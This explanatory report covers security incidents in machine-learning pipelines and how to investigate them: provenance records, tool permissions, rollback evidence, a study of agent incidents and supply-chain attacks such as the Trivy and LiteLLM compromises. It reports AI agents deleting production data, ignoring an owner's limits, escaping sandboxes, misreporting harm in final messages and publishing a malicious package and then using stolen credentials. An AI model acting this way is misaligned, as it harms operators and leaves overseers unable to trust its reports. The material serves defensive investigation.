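# Tracing security incidents in machine-learning pipelines: artifact provenance, tool permissions and rollback evidence

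## What are the parts of a machine-learning pipeline, and what counts as evidence about them?

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps an organisation takes to gather data, train a model on it and deploy the model in a product. Every step leaves behind artifacts, which are stored items such as datasets, model files, software packages, prompts and settings. When a deployed system leaks data, runs hostile code or takes a damaging action, investigators use artifacts and logs to reconstruct what happened. They often work for the operator, the organisation that runs the system. The operator may have trained the model itself or may rent it from another company.

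Suppose that an online shop runs a support assistant: a language model with access to the order database and to a function that pays refunds. Over one weekend the assistant refunds several hundred purchases that the shop's rules exclude. The accounts team notices on Monday, when any of these explanations could still be true:

- Someone planted false examples in the data that taught the model how to handle refunds.
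- Someone altered the refund policy in the assistant's document store, or uploaded the wrong draft of it.
- A customer attached a file containing a prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model treats as an instruction.
- The company that supplies the model replaced it with a newer version.
- An engineer rewrote the assistant's instructions on Friday afternoon.
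- A software package on the shop's server contained hostile code.
- The refund function never checked whether an order qualified, and no customer had put it to the test before.
- A thief obtained the assistant's password for the payment system and issued the refunds without the model.
- Nobody attacked or changed anything, and the model misjudged the requests.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a similar invented case, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. They consider much the same possible causes: poisoned training data, a corrupted document, prompt injection, a model update and weak checks on the transaction tool. They also want investigators to consider that a model working as designed may have done harm without any attack.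 This is sensible, because a team that assumes an attack is likely to conclude that there was one. Each explanation involves a different part of the pipeline, so any surviving traces will be in different files.

### From raw data to a working agent

Data collection comes first. Engineers gather web crawls, purchased datasets and the organisation's own records, then clean the material, remove duplicates and often pay people to label it. For the shop, this might mean three years of support conversations, with labels on the ones that staff handled well. The artifacts are the raw data, the cleaned and labelled versions, the labelling instructions and the settings of the software that moved the data. Those settings are easy to overlook, but Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a changed routing rule can alter the make-up of a dataset while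 the sources and the training code stay the same.

Engineers identify which version of a dataset someone used by computing a digest, a short fixed-length value derived from the file's bytes. Changing a single bit produces a completely different digest, according to *Digital Fingerprint*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two files with the same digest are, for practical purposes, the same file, even if their names differ. The open-source tool DVC, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, builds on this idea by storing data by content, so that one entry in a project's history identifies the exact bytes of every input.

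Training turns the data into weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Most organisations fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own, instead of training one from scratch. This stage also produces checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), training code, settings and performance measurements. Sometimes it produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works properly only on top of one exact base model.

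An engineer can read a script or a prompt and work out what it does, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. Retraining does not help either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machine give different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus note. A model's provenance is the checkable record of where it came from, who made it, from what inputs and by what process. Someone has to write this record when the model is made, because an operator cannot recover it later by repeating the work.

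In packaging, engineers convert the weights to a format that runs efficiently and assemble the software that will run them, usually as a container image, which bundles a program with nearly everything it needs. A common conversion is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The quantized model can behave differently from the original but often keeps its name. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative software stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it drew in 11,508 packages through dependencies, so an operator of such a stack never selected most of the code it runs.

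Developers may attach a digital signature to a package or image at this stage. The developer computes the file's digest and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes, but the signature doesn't prove anything else. A developer can unknowingly sign a harmful file, and a thief with the key can sign any file.

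Finished models go into a model registry, a catalogue of versions that shows which one the operator has approved for use. The registry often includes the test results behind each approval, and older versions if the operator keeps them. Keeping older versions makes a rollback possible, in which the operator returns a model, configuration or data store to an earlier version. A careful operator also keeps the version being replaced and writes a rollback record stating which version replaced which, when, who made the change and why.

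*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a pipeline with thorough record-keeping. The pipeline's five stages are two rounds of training, followed by conversion, deployment and evaluation. At each stage, the system saves a file called a manifest alongside the artifact, describing the artifact and its origins. It also sends a copy of the manifest to a central registry, so the description stays with the artifact even if the registry is unavailable.

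Deployment copies the approved version to the servers that answer customers. Its artifacts are mostly configuration, which sets what version runs on each machine and which customers reach it. An engineer can switch every customer to a different model by editing one routing rule, without touching a model file. The configuration also tends to contain credentials, which are the passwords, access tokens and keys that a system accepts as proof of identity. Anyone who holds a credential can do what it permits, and the system often cannot tell the rightful holder from a thief. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) write that the developer's copy and the server's copy may differ, and that the difference can be essential evidence.

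The serving system then assembles the model's input. For each request, it combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and any relevant passages it finds in the document store through a searchable index. Filters known as guardrails may block or rewrite the answer before it reaches the customer. This stage adds prompts, documents, the index, filter rules and request logs to the list of artifacts. Many of these change far more often than the weights do. Staff at the shop might revise the returns policy every week while the model stays the same for months.

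The last part of the pipeline is the tools, which are functions that a model can call to act outside itself, such as by running a command, querying a database or sending a payment. An agent is software that lets a language model choose its own tool calls and use what they return to pick the next step. The shop's assistant is a simple agent. Each tool has a description for the model, code that carries out the call and, in many cases, a credential. Each call can leave a log entry. Staeves and colleagues treat the existence of a tool as evidence of what a system might have been able to do, and use the traces of a call to establish that the system used it.

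No single person holds all of this evidence. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the security of a pipeline among eight roles, from data engineers to business managers. Evidence split between companies is harder to bring together. An operator that rents its model has the prompts, documents and tool logs but not the weights or the training data. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, the model's supplier can link the assistant's behavior to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The financial firm reaches medium confidence from its logs, and a regulator who sees only outputs cannot tell whether the model or its input was at fault.

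### What was running, what it was allowed to do, and what changed

Investigators of the refunds need to establish separately what was running, what it was allowed to do, and what anyone changed.

"What was running" means the exact version of everything that shaped each refund: weights, system prompt, documents, filters and code. Names are poor evidence of versions. NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* gives the example of a hostile program named calculator.exe, and tells analysts to verify a file's digest before they look up its name. Model names are also poor evidence, because a supplier can change a rented model without changing its name, and the customer has no file to check. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog.

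The second question concerns effective permissions, meaning everything an agent can do with its tools and credentials, whatever its instructions say. The shop may have instructed the assistant in its prompt never to refund an order older than 30 days. But if the payment system accepts a refund of any order from the assistant's credential, the assistant could still refund older orders, because the prompt does not enforce the limit. The evidence of these permissions is the tool's code and the access rules as they stood that weekend.

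Changes matter both before and after an incident. An engineer who restores last week's prompt after an incident has altered the evidence. Investigators therefore begin with a snapshot, a copy of the system's state at a known moment that nobody then modifies, and keep a chain of custody for it. NIST's glossary entry *Chain of Custody* defines this as documentation of each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of its collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. A digest computed at collection lets anyone confirm later that the copy has not changed.

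Answering one question does not necessarily answer the others. The shop could establish which model answered customers on Saturday and still not know that someone had removed the refund limit on Friday and restored it on Sunday night.

An investigator cannot answer any of the three questions from a firewall log alone, though many security teams would start with logs from the network perimeter, the firewalls and access controls between an operator's systems and the internet. According to NIST, firewall logs typically record the date and time, the source and destination addresses, the protocol and the port numbers. They usually omit the content of the traffic, and many cover mainly the connections that the firewall refused. At best, the shop's log would show that its server contacted the payment company at 14:02 on Saturday, as it does for a legitimate refund. The entry would not identify the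 model version, the refund limit or Friday's edit.

The log can still show when an event happened, or that a server sent data to an address nobody recognises. But most of the relevant activity is in what NIST calls the application layer, the data that programs exchange, and for a support assistant much of that data is ordinary text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes, it can be hard to prove what data an AI system accessed or what actions occurred.

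Staeves and colleagues would start with ordinary paperwork, such as version histories, audit results and test reports, and examine the model only as a last resort, because no reliable method exists for analysing it. They tried their catalogue on the US investigation of the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Of the 30 AI-related artifacts in the public file, 26 were policies, procedures, audits and similar records, and the other four were sensor data or the system's outputs. This is one case, and a car with a human safety driver involves more staffing policies than a refund assistant does. Still, the advice is sound for the shop, because checking Friday's edits takes an hour and interpreting the weights may never succeed.

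### Causes and gaps in the evidence

A cause of an incident is something that helped bring about the harm, such as a refund function that never checked eligibility. An evidence gap is a missing record that would have let investigators tell one possible cause from another. If nobody kept a copy of Saturday's prompt, the missing copy is an evidence gap, but it did not cause any refunds to be paid.

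Cesarano and Monperrus describe an assistant that draws on a document store and begins to give worse answers. Within the same two weeks, its operator has rebuilt the document index, tightened a guardrail and edited the system prompt. The dashboards measure speed and errors, so they show no problem. No record links any answer to the versions that produced it, so the team cannot tell which of the three changes is responsible.

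A missing rollback record can do similar damage. Suppose the shop's engineers restore Thursday's model and prompt on Monday, and the refunds stop. The restart may have ended a conversation that contained injected text, or the customers exploiting the fault may have paused for the day, so the engineers could be wrong to blame the newer version. If they overwrote the weekend's version without keeping a record, they cannot test these explanations. If the true cause is a doctored file in the document store, which the rollback did not touch, the refunds can begin again.

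A well-documented case of such a gap comes from outside AI. In May and June 2023, an espionage group with links to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) recounts that the group had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge access tokens. Some of the causes are clear. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but left it working, and a flaw in its software let a key for consumer accounts open corporate ones.

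Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months after the discovery it still did not know how or when the theft took place. Microsoft (2023) had at first proposed that the key leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its system fails, but conceded that it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its retention policies. It later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key.

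Poor logging can delay detection, but the missing logs did not let the intruders in. The State Department discovered this intrusion through a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service, and by then the group was already inside. Microsoft could invalidate the stolen key without knowing how it had leaked, and believed that doing so ended the group's access. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024, it was still unclear whether the group had also taken other keys.

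## Do security failures in deployed AI systems start inside the pipeline or at the network edge?

An operator that expects hostile packages and over-powerful agents will spend its money on model registries, access rules and tool logs, while one that expects break-ins will spend it on firewalls and patches. The case for registries and logs rests partly on the claim that AI security failures often begin in artifacts and permissions rather than in breaches of the network perimeter.

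Determining whether more security failures in AI systems start inside the pipeline or at the network edge would require a sample covering every kind of failure, with each starting point established by the same method. The public counts are narrower. Catalogues of agent incidents leave out most breaches at the network edge, and surveys of data breaches rarely separate AI systems from other computers. These counts support the claim that failures often start inside the pipeline, but they cannot show whether more start there than at the network edge.

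### Incidents in which an agent did the damage

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the claim. The team built a system called ROGUE-AI to collect public reports of agent incidents and rebuild the incidents offline. An incident qualified if an agent acted through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Language models carried out the searches and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

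A model then compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own account, a security advisory or the victim's description. It confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Three records in ten needed correcting, so a count taken from headlines would contain many errors.

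Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for rebuilding. In these, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and reproducing it would not require training a model. Only 29 of the 199 have news coverage as their sole source.

Two models from different companies labelled each incident independently, and a third settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Where a report gave several causes, the labellers took the one closest to the agent's decision. They used nine root causes for the eligible incidents:

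| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text in a web page, email, document or similar source as an instruction | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited | 27 |
| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox in pursuit of its goal | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, account or amount | 25 |
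| Untrusted component | Used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | Stated false facts that someone relied on | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Made an error worse while trying to recover from it | 2 |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion or pressure in a conversation | 1 |

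Untrusted instructions, the cause of prompt injection, account for 41% of the incidents, but that share mostly reflects what security researchers choose to demonstrate. In 89 of the 199 incidents, researchers attacked a shipped product to show it was possible, and 76 of those demonstrations used prompt injection. Another 28 incidents come from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 from reports of attack campaigns.

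Of the remaining 72 incidents, which all caused real-world harm, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), followed by goal overreach (10) and instruction disregard (7). Data loss was the most frequent harm, with 32 cases, compared with 10 of data disclosure. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, and an email assistant stopped following its owner's instruction to only suggest deletions and deleted more than 200 messages.

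The labels are accurate enough to support this contrast, but the exact counts are uncertain. An author read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final root cause in every one. A model that relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the earlier labels matched the root cause in only 55. Its labels for whether an attacker was involved matched in 66. Even if all six mismatches were attacks that the earlier labels missed, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker.

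A greater worry is that some harms are easier to notice than others. The owner of a deleted database finds out within hours and may well write about it, while a company may never learn that its assistant sent a document to a stranger. Real-world prompt injection could therefore be more common than two cases in 72.

Untrusted components and unchecked authority, the two causes that correspond most directly to artifacts and permissions, make up 48 of the 199 incidents, or about a quarter. That share understates the role of permissions, because the labellers chose unchecked authority only when no other cause applied. Excessive permissions often let an earlier error do damage. An agent that deletes the wrong database, for example, has mistaken its target, but it also held credentials that allowed the deletion.

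Of the eligible incidents, 63 date from 2025 and 136 from January to October 2026. Most of the growth came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while attacks and demonstrated attacks rose from 50 to 59. The rise does not show that any given agent became more dangerous, because more people gave agents real work in that period and journalists had more reason to write about the results.

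### What happened when researchers rebuilt the incidents

A news report alone cannot establish, for example, that an agent deleted a database because the test system shared it with the live site. Wang and colleagues therefore built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents, each with a matched control meant to remove only the suspected cause. They ran agents built on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, normally three times in each condition.

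The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% of control runs. One test recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. The five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of 30 control runs.

A program judged each run by the files, accounts and messages left at the end. It ignored the agent's own report of what it had done, which was sensible because the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful runs.

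ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications. The five current models caused harm in 57 of them during the main runs. The researchers then diagnosed the failed replications and reproduced another 39, 23 of them unchanged on older or weaker models and 16 after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. The 89% is therefore evidence that most of the reported harms can happen, but weaker evidence about what current models will do.

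Untrusted components caused harm most often, in 49% to 73% of runs. When a user asks an agent to install a package, the agent will generally follow the package's setup steps, as the package's author intends. Unchecked authority caused harm in 29% to 44% of runs, and untrusted instructions in 0% to 28%. On all five models, the replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with untrusted instructions.

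Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models explained 2%. The data, tools and credentials around an agent, together with the task, mattered far more than which model it used. This is the study's strongest evidence for looking beyond the model's weights.

The rates are not estimates of how often commercial products fail. When the researchers ran ten of the replications in two shipped coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, each agent caused harm in 3 of 30 runs. All of that harm came from one scenario, in which the agent copied placeholders for files stored in the cloud and then deleted the originals.

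Wang and colleagues also tested defences drawn from the incident reports and the vendors' fixes:

- **Instructions and labels** told the model to follow a rule or marked which text came from outside. Harm still occurred in up to 28% of runs, depending on the model.
- **Checks on tools**, such as lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials and spending caps, reduced harm to between 2% and 5% of runs. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the check, harm rose to between 10% and 43%.
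- **Tracking where data came from** prevented all harm in the ordinary tests. Attempts to get around it succeeded in three runs, on two of the five models.
- **Confirmation by a user** prevented all harm, but the user was a simulation that approved only what the task required. A tired employee with forty requests to approve may be less careful. The researchers did not try to get around this defence.

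Filters that look for injected instructions would not have helped in the 62 real-world incidents without an attacker, because those incidents involved no injected text. A plain warning did reduce harm. When the researchers attached a note describing the hazard and its consequence to each tool result, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the other models caused harm in at most 62% of runs. With a neutral note of the same length, harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%. But operators can write such warnings only for hazards they already know about.

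Researchers replicated an attack that changed a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. When approval was tied to the tool's name, the attack caused harm in 15 of 16 runs. When approval was tied to a digest of the description, which software rechecked at every call, the attack was stopped in all 16 runs.

### Why the catalogue cannot settle the question

The catalogue includes only incidents in which an agent acted through a tool. It therefore leaves out cases where a thief copied training data from an unprotected server or logged in to a customer database with a stolen password. Wang and colleagues also excluded incidents in which the vendor's own infrastructure failed.

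The labels bias the result in the same direction. If an intruder breaks into the online shop's network and plants false instructions in the document store, and the support assistant follows them, the study would label the cause an untrusted instruction, because it records the cause closest to the agent's decision. The break-in would not appear in the table. The 199 incidents would look like pipeline failures even if perimeter breaches of AI systems were ten times as common. The study set out to explain what agents do, so this is not a fault in it.

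Uneven reporting also biases public lists of security failures. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for outsiders to report a security flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Outsiders who find a problem at one of the other vendors have less guidance about whether the vendor wants a report, and some problems presumably never reach a public list.

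*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a trained classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, 753 of which the researchers analysed by hand. The most frequent problems included incompatible dependencies and unsafe deserialization, in which loading a saved file can run code hidden inside it. These are pipeline problems, but the researchers counted discussions, and developers may discuss flaws that nobody ever exploits. People who maintain model code also have little reason to discuss a misconfigured firewall on these sites.

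### What the breach surveys counted

IBM's annual survey of data breaches covers AI systems. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises Ponemon Institute research on 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The organisations came from 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The previous year's share was 13%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

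Every organisation in the 2026 sample had suffered a breach, so the 20% does not describe AI operators in general. The figure of one breach in four in IBM's title, by contrast, covers attacks that criminals carried out with the help of AI, mostly through faked identities and AI-enabled malware, and the victims of these attacks may not run any AI system.

The most common causes of the breaches that targeted AI were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding environment rather than flaws in a particular model.

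The categories can include both perimeter failures and failures inside the pipeline, so these figures do not show that incidents start at the network edge. A compromised plug-in may be a hostile artifact that an engineer installed, or a sound one that an intruder reached from the internet. A cloud misconfiguration may be a storage folder open to everyone, which is a perimeter failure, or an internal account with far too much access, which is a permissions failure. The numbers are also small, since a fifth of 602 organisations is about 120, and 27% of those would be roughly 33.

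IBM also reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole survey, only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% would lack them. The higher share among breached organisations suggests a link between missing controls and breaches, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other or show which control would have stopped which breach.

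Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes a much larger count. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supplied data. Intruders first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials in 13%. Both percentages exclude breaches that began with an error or with an insider's misuse of access.

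These are the best available figures for how intruders enter organisations, but they don't show whether security failures in AI systems start inside the pipeline or at the network edge. Verizon sorts attackers' targets into servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media, and doesn't separate servers that run language models from other servers.

Verizon's definitions also exclude much of the harm in the agent catalogue. A breach requires the confirmed disclosure of data to someone without authorisation. An agent that deletes a database, as Replit's coding agent did in 2025, does not necessarily disclose the data to anyone, so the deletion alone does not count as a breach. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72 real-world agent incidents. The two sources therefore describe largely separate sets of events, and a ratio of their figures would be meaningless.

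### Open servers and stolen tokens

AI systems do have ordinary perimeter problems. Ollama is an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, only the same machine can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 Ollama hosts on the public internet over 293 days of scanning. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the observations.

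About 48% of the hosts advertised support for calling tools. The researchers relied on descriptions that the hosts returned when queried, which do not show which tools the owners had connected. The researchers therefore counted opportunities for an attack rather than actual attacks. Even so, SentinelLABS rates the combination of public exposure, weak authentication and tools as the most severe risk it found. If the model on such a server has permission to read files, a stranger who reaches the server can ask for a summary of them and may not need to break into the file store.

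Stolen credentials can make the network perimeter almost irrelevant. In a 2025 campaign that Verizon describes, attackers obtained access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a plug-in for the customer-management platform Salesforce, and used them to take data belonging to the plug-in's customers. The customers' firewalls had nothing to block, because the data was on Salesforce's servers and the tokens were genuine.

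Verizon traces many such cloud incidents to missing multi-factor authentication, credentials that nobody replaced, or accounts with more privileges than they needed. In a separate set of cloud environments run by third parties, organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions.

Unpatched software adds to the exposure. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited. The figure covers software of all kinds, and model servers use the same operating systems and network equipment as other servers.

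### How often, and why the answer is frequently both

The answer depends on the kind of failure. For deliberate attacks on AI systems, IBM's respondents most often blamed connected applications and cloud settings, where the perimeter and the pipeline overlap. When damage by agents became public, there was usually no intruder. The agent had a task and a credential, and was mistaken about what it was acting on. No source here gives the share of all AI security failures that began at the perimeter, and any precise percentage is suspect.

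The question is hard to answer partly because a single incident can have more than one starting point. SC Media reports a case from a 2026 roundup by the OWASP Generative AI Security Project. An Anthropic model under evaluation found setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent software package. The model created a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them, a security scanner, exposed credentials that the model then used to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

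For Anthropic, this was a permissions failure, because an agent under test could publish software publicly. For the security vendor, it began with a hostile package and continued with stolen credentials, and its logs might have shown what looked like a valid login. Both descriptions are correct. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was similarly mixed, as OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their network restrictions and then exploited exposed credentials and application flaws.

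How common an attack technique appears depends on how breaches are counted. In Verizon's data, credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but appeared at some point in 39%. An incident catalogue for AI could likewise record the point of entry, any hostile or altered artifact, and the permissions that made the damage possible. An incident could then count under all three, without anyone having to decide which was the real cause.

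An investigator should separate how an attacker got in from why the system allowed the damage. Suppose a thief found the shop assistant's payment credential on an exposed server and used it to refund several hundred purchases. The exposed server explains how the thief got in, but not why the payment system accepted every refund, including those for orders outside the shop's 30-day limit. Closing the server would keep out the next thief who tried that route, but enforcing the limit in the payment system would block late refunds from anyone using the credential, including a confused assistant.

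## How do harmful models, datasets and packages enter a pipeline?

A thief who wants the payment credential of the online shop's assistant can publish a harmful artifact where the shop's engineers get their software and wait for them to install it. The thief doesn't have to find an exposed server, because the shop's own systems request the download and the firewall permits it. Engineers usually check an artifact's name, version number or file type, so the thief only has to get that one detail right.

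### Model files and loader scripts

Many models circulate as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call Python functions, including ones that run commands. A harmful file can therefore take over a server while the model loads. Engineers tend to trust these files because they think of weights as numbers.

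Investigators can probably find the file, because download software usually caches a copy. They can compute its digest and list its instructions without loading it. The server's process log may show the model-serving program starting a command shell or contacting an unfamiliar address seconds after it opened the file.

Other repositories include their code openly. A model with an unusual design may need its own Python script to load, and Hugging Face's Transformers library will run that script if the engineer sets the trust_remote_code option. Engineers often set it because they are following the model's instructions. The option stays visible in the deployment code, and the script usually stays in the cache. Datasets can be dangerous too, and a malicious one played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

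Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, holds only the weights and a short description of their names, types and shapes. Loading a Safetensors file does not run anything in it. The format does not protect against a loader script in the same repository or a hostile package on the server, and it can hold weights that someone trained to misbehave. PyTorch, a widely used training library, began refusing any pickle instruction outside a permitted list by default in 2025. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw let crafted files bypass it.

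File scanners search for known signs of harm, such as a pickle instruction that starts a command shell, so they catch careless attackers but can miss others. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files contained an error partway through. The malicious instructions came before the error, so they still ran, and the site's scanner had not flagged the files as unsafe.

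A vulnerability scanner is also unlikely to catch new code that an attacker publishes under a trusted name. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* describes a software image that attackers published with stolen credentials, and notes that a vulnerability scanner would not be expected to flag it. These scanners look for known bugs, and the attackers had not exploited one.

### Lookalike and re-registered names

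Anyone can register a name that resembles a well-known one. In May 2026 a fake repository named "privacy-filter" appeared on Hugging Face. Its download count is unreliable evidence of how many people it reached, because the counter records file requests and one script can make thousands. A high count also makes visitors more likely to trust a repository, so attackers have a reason to inflate it.

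The best trace of a lookalike is its full name in the download log, including the account that published it, because the shop's engineers may remember only that they installed "the privacy filter". The account's creation date also helps, since an account a few days old is unlikely to belong to an established developer.

An attacker can also take over a genuine model name. Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name, and when an owner deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the account name. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that opened a remote connection. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models under the old names, and deploying these models gave the researchers access to the environment that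 served them.

The name in an operator's configuration stays the same in such a case, so investigators have to compare files. A digest from before the change will not match one from after it, and the new repository's history will begin after the operator first used the model. An operator that keeps its own copy in its model registry avoids the problem, because its servers no longer download from the public name.

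### Instruction files for coding agents

Some harmful artifacts contain no program. Many coding agents follow standing instructions in a file named AGENTS.md, where a project's developers explain how to build and test their software. An attacker who gets text into that file can direct the agent. The attacker might add the text through a code change that a developer accepts without reading closely, or through a package that writes the file during installation.

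Skills create a similar risk. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Attackers have published malicious skills on ClawHub, a public catalogue for the agent program OpenClaw. A skill can present a malicious download as an ordinary setup step. Agents may well comply, as they often did with untrusted components in the replications by Wang and colleagues.

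A project's version history normally shows who added a line to AGENTS.md and when. But if a package wrote the file on a temporary build machine, the history won't include the change, and the file will disappear with the machine. The agent's log of what it read may then be the only evidence.

### Moved tags and the Trivy scanner

Software projects label releases with version tags. On GitHub, whoever controls a project can usually move a tag to different content, so a build script that names a tag will run whatever the tag points to at that moment.

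Attackers exploited this in March 2026 through Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish software. A scanner has to read many files, so it often runs where it can also read credentials.

The component trivy-action runs the Trivy scanner on GitHub's build service. On March 19, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, a criminal group known as TeamPCP pointed 76 of the component's 77 tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a related component. The code copied credentials from the build machine's memory and files, then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal. Aqua Security (2026) says the attackers also published a malicious release of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4.

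Pinning by digest protects a script against a moved tag. GitHub gives every saved state of a project a digest, an identifier computed from its contents, and a script that names the digest keeps running the same code even if the tag moves. GitHub build logs normally record the digest behind each tag, so investigators can establish what a job ran on March 19 even after the project repairs its tags.

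### How the LiteLLM releases were poisoned

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI that connects applications to models from many suppliers. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python registry PyPI, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The gateway often holds an access key for every supplier it connects to, so one compromised server can expose all of those keys.

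LiteLLM's build pipeline used a scanner called Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three things that contributed to the compromise. The pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up a compromised one. Every step ran in a shared environment on CircleCI, a build service, which let the scanner read credentials that only the publishing step needed. Those credentials were also long-lived, so whoever stole them could use them later elsewhere.

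Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the pipeline installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package installer. If so, LiteLLM probably ran the malicious release rather than code from a moved tag. Snyk also places the theft on a GitHub build machine, while LiteLLM says it happened on CircleCI. LiteLLM is better placed to know which service it used, but a job log showing the exact Trivy version would be better evidence than either account.

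On March 24 the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that they bypassed the build pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that neither version had a matching tag or release in the project's GitHub repository. The absence of both helps distinguish a stolen publishing credential from tampering with the source code. LiteLLM later cleared 20 earlier PyPI releases by comparing their contents with the corresponding source.

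The harmful code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway's server component. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, litellm_init.pth, which Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, server login keys, database passwords and model access keys. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered the day before.

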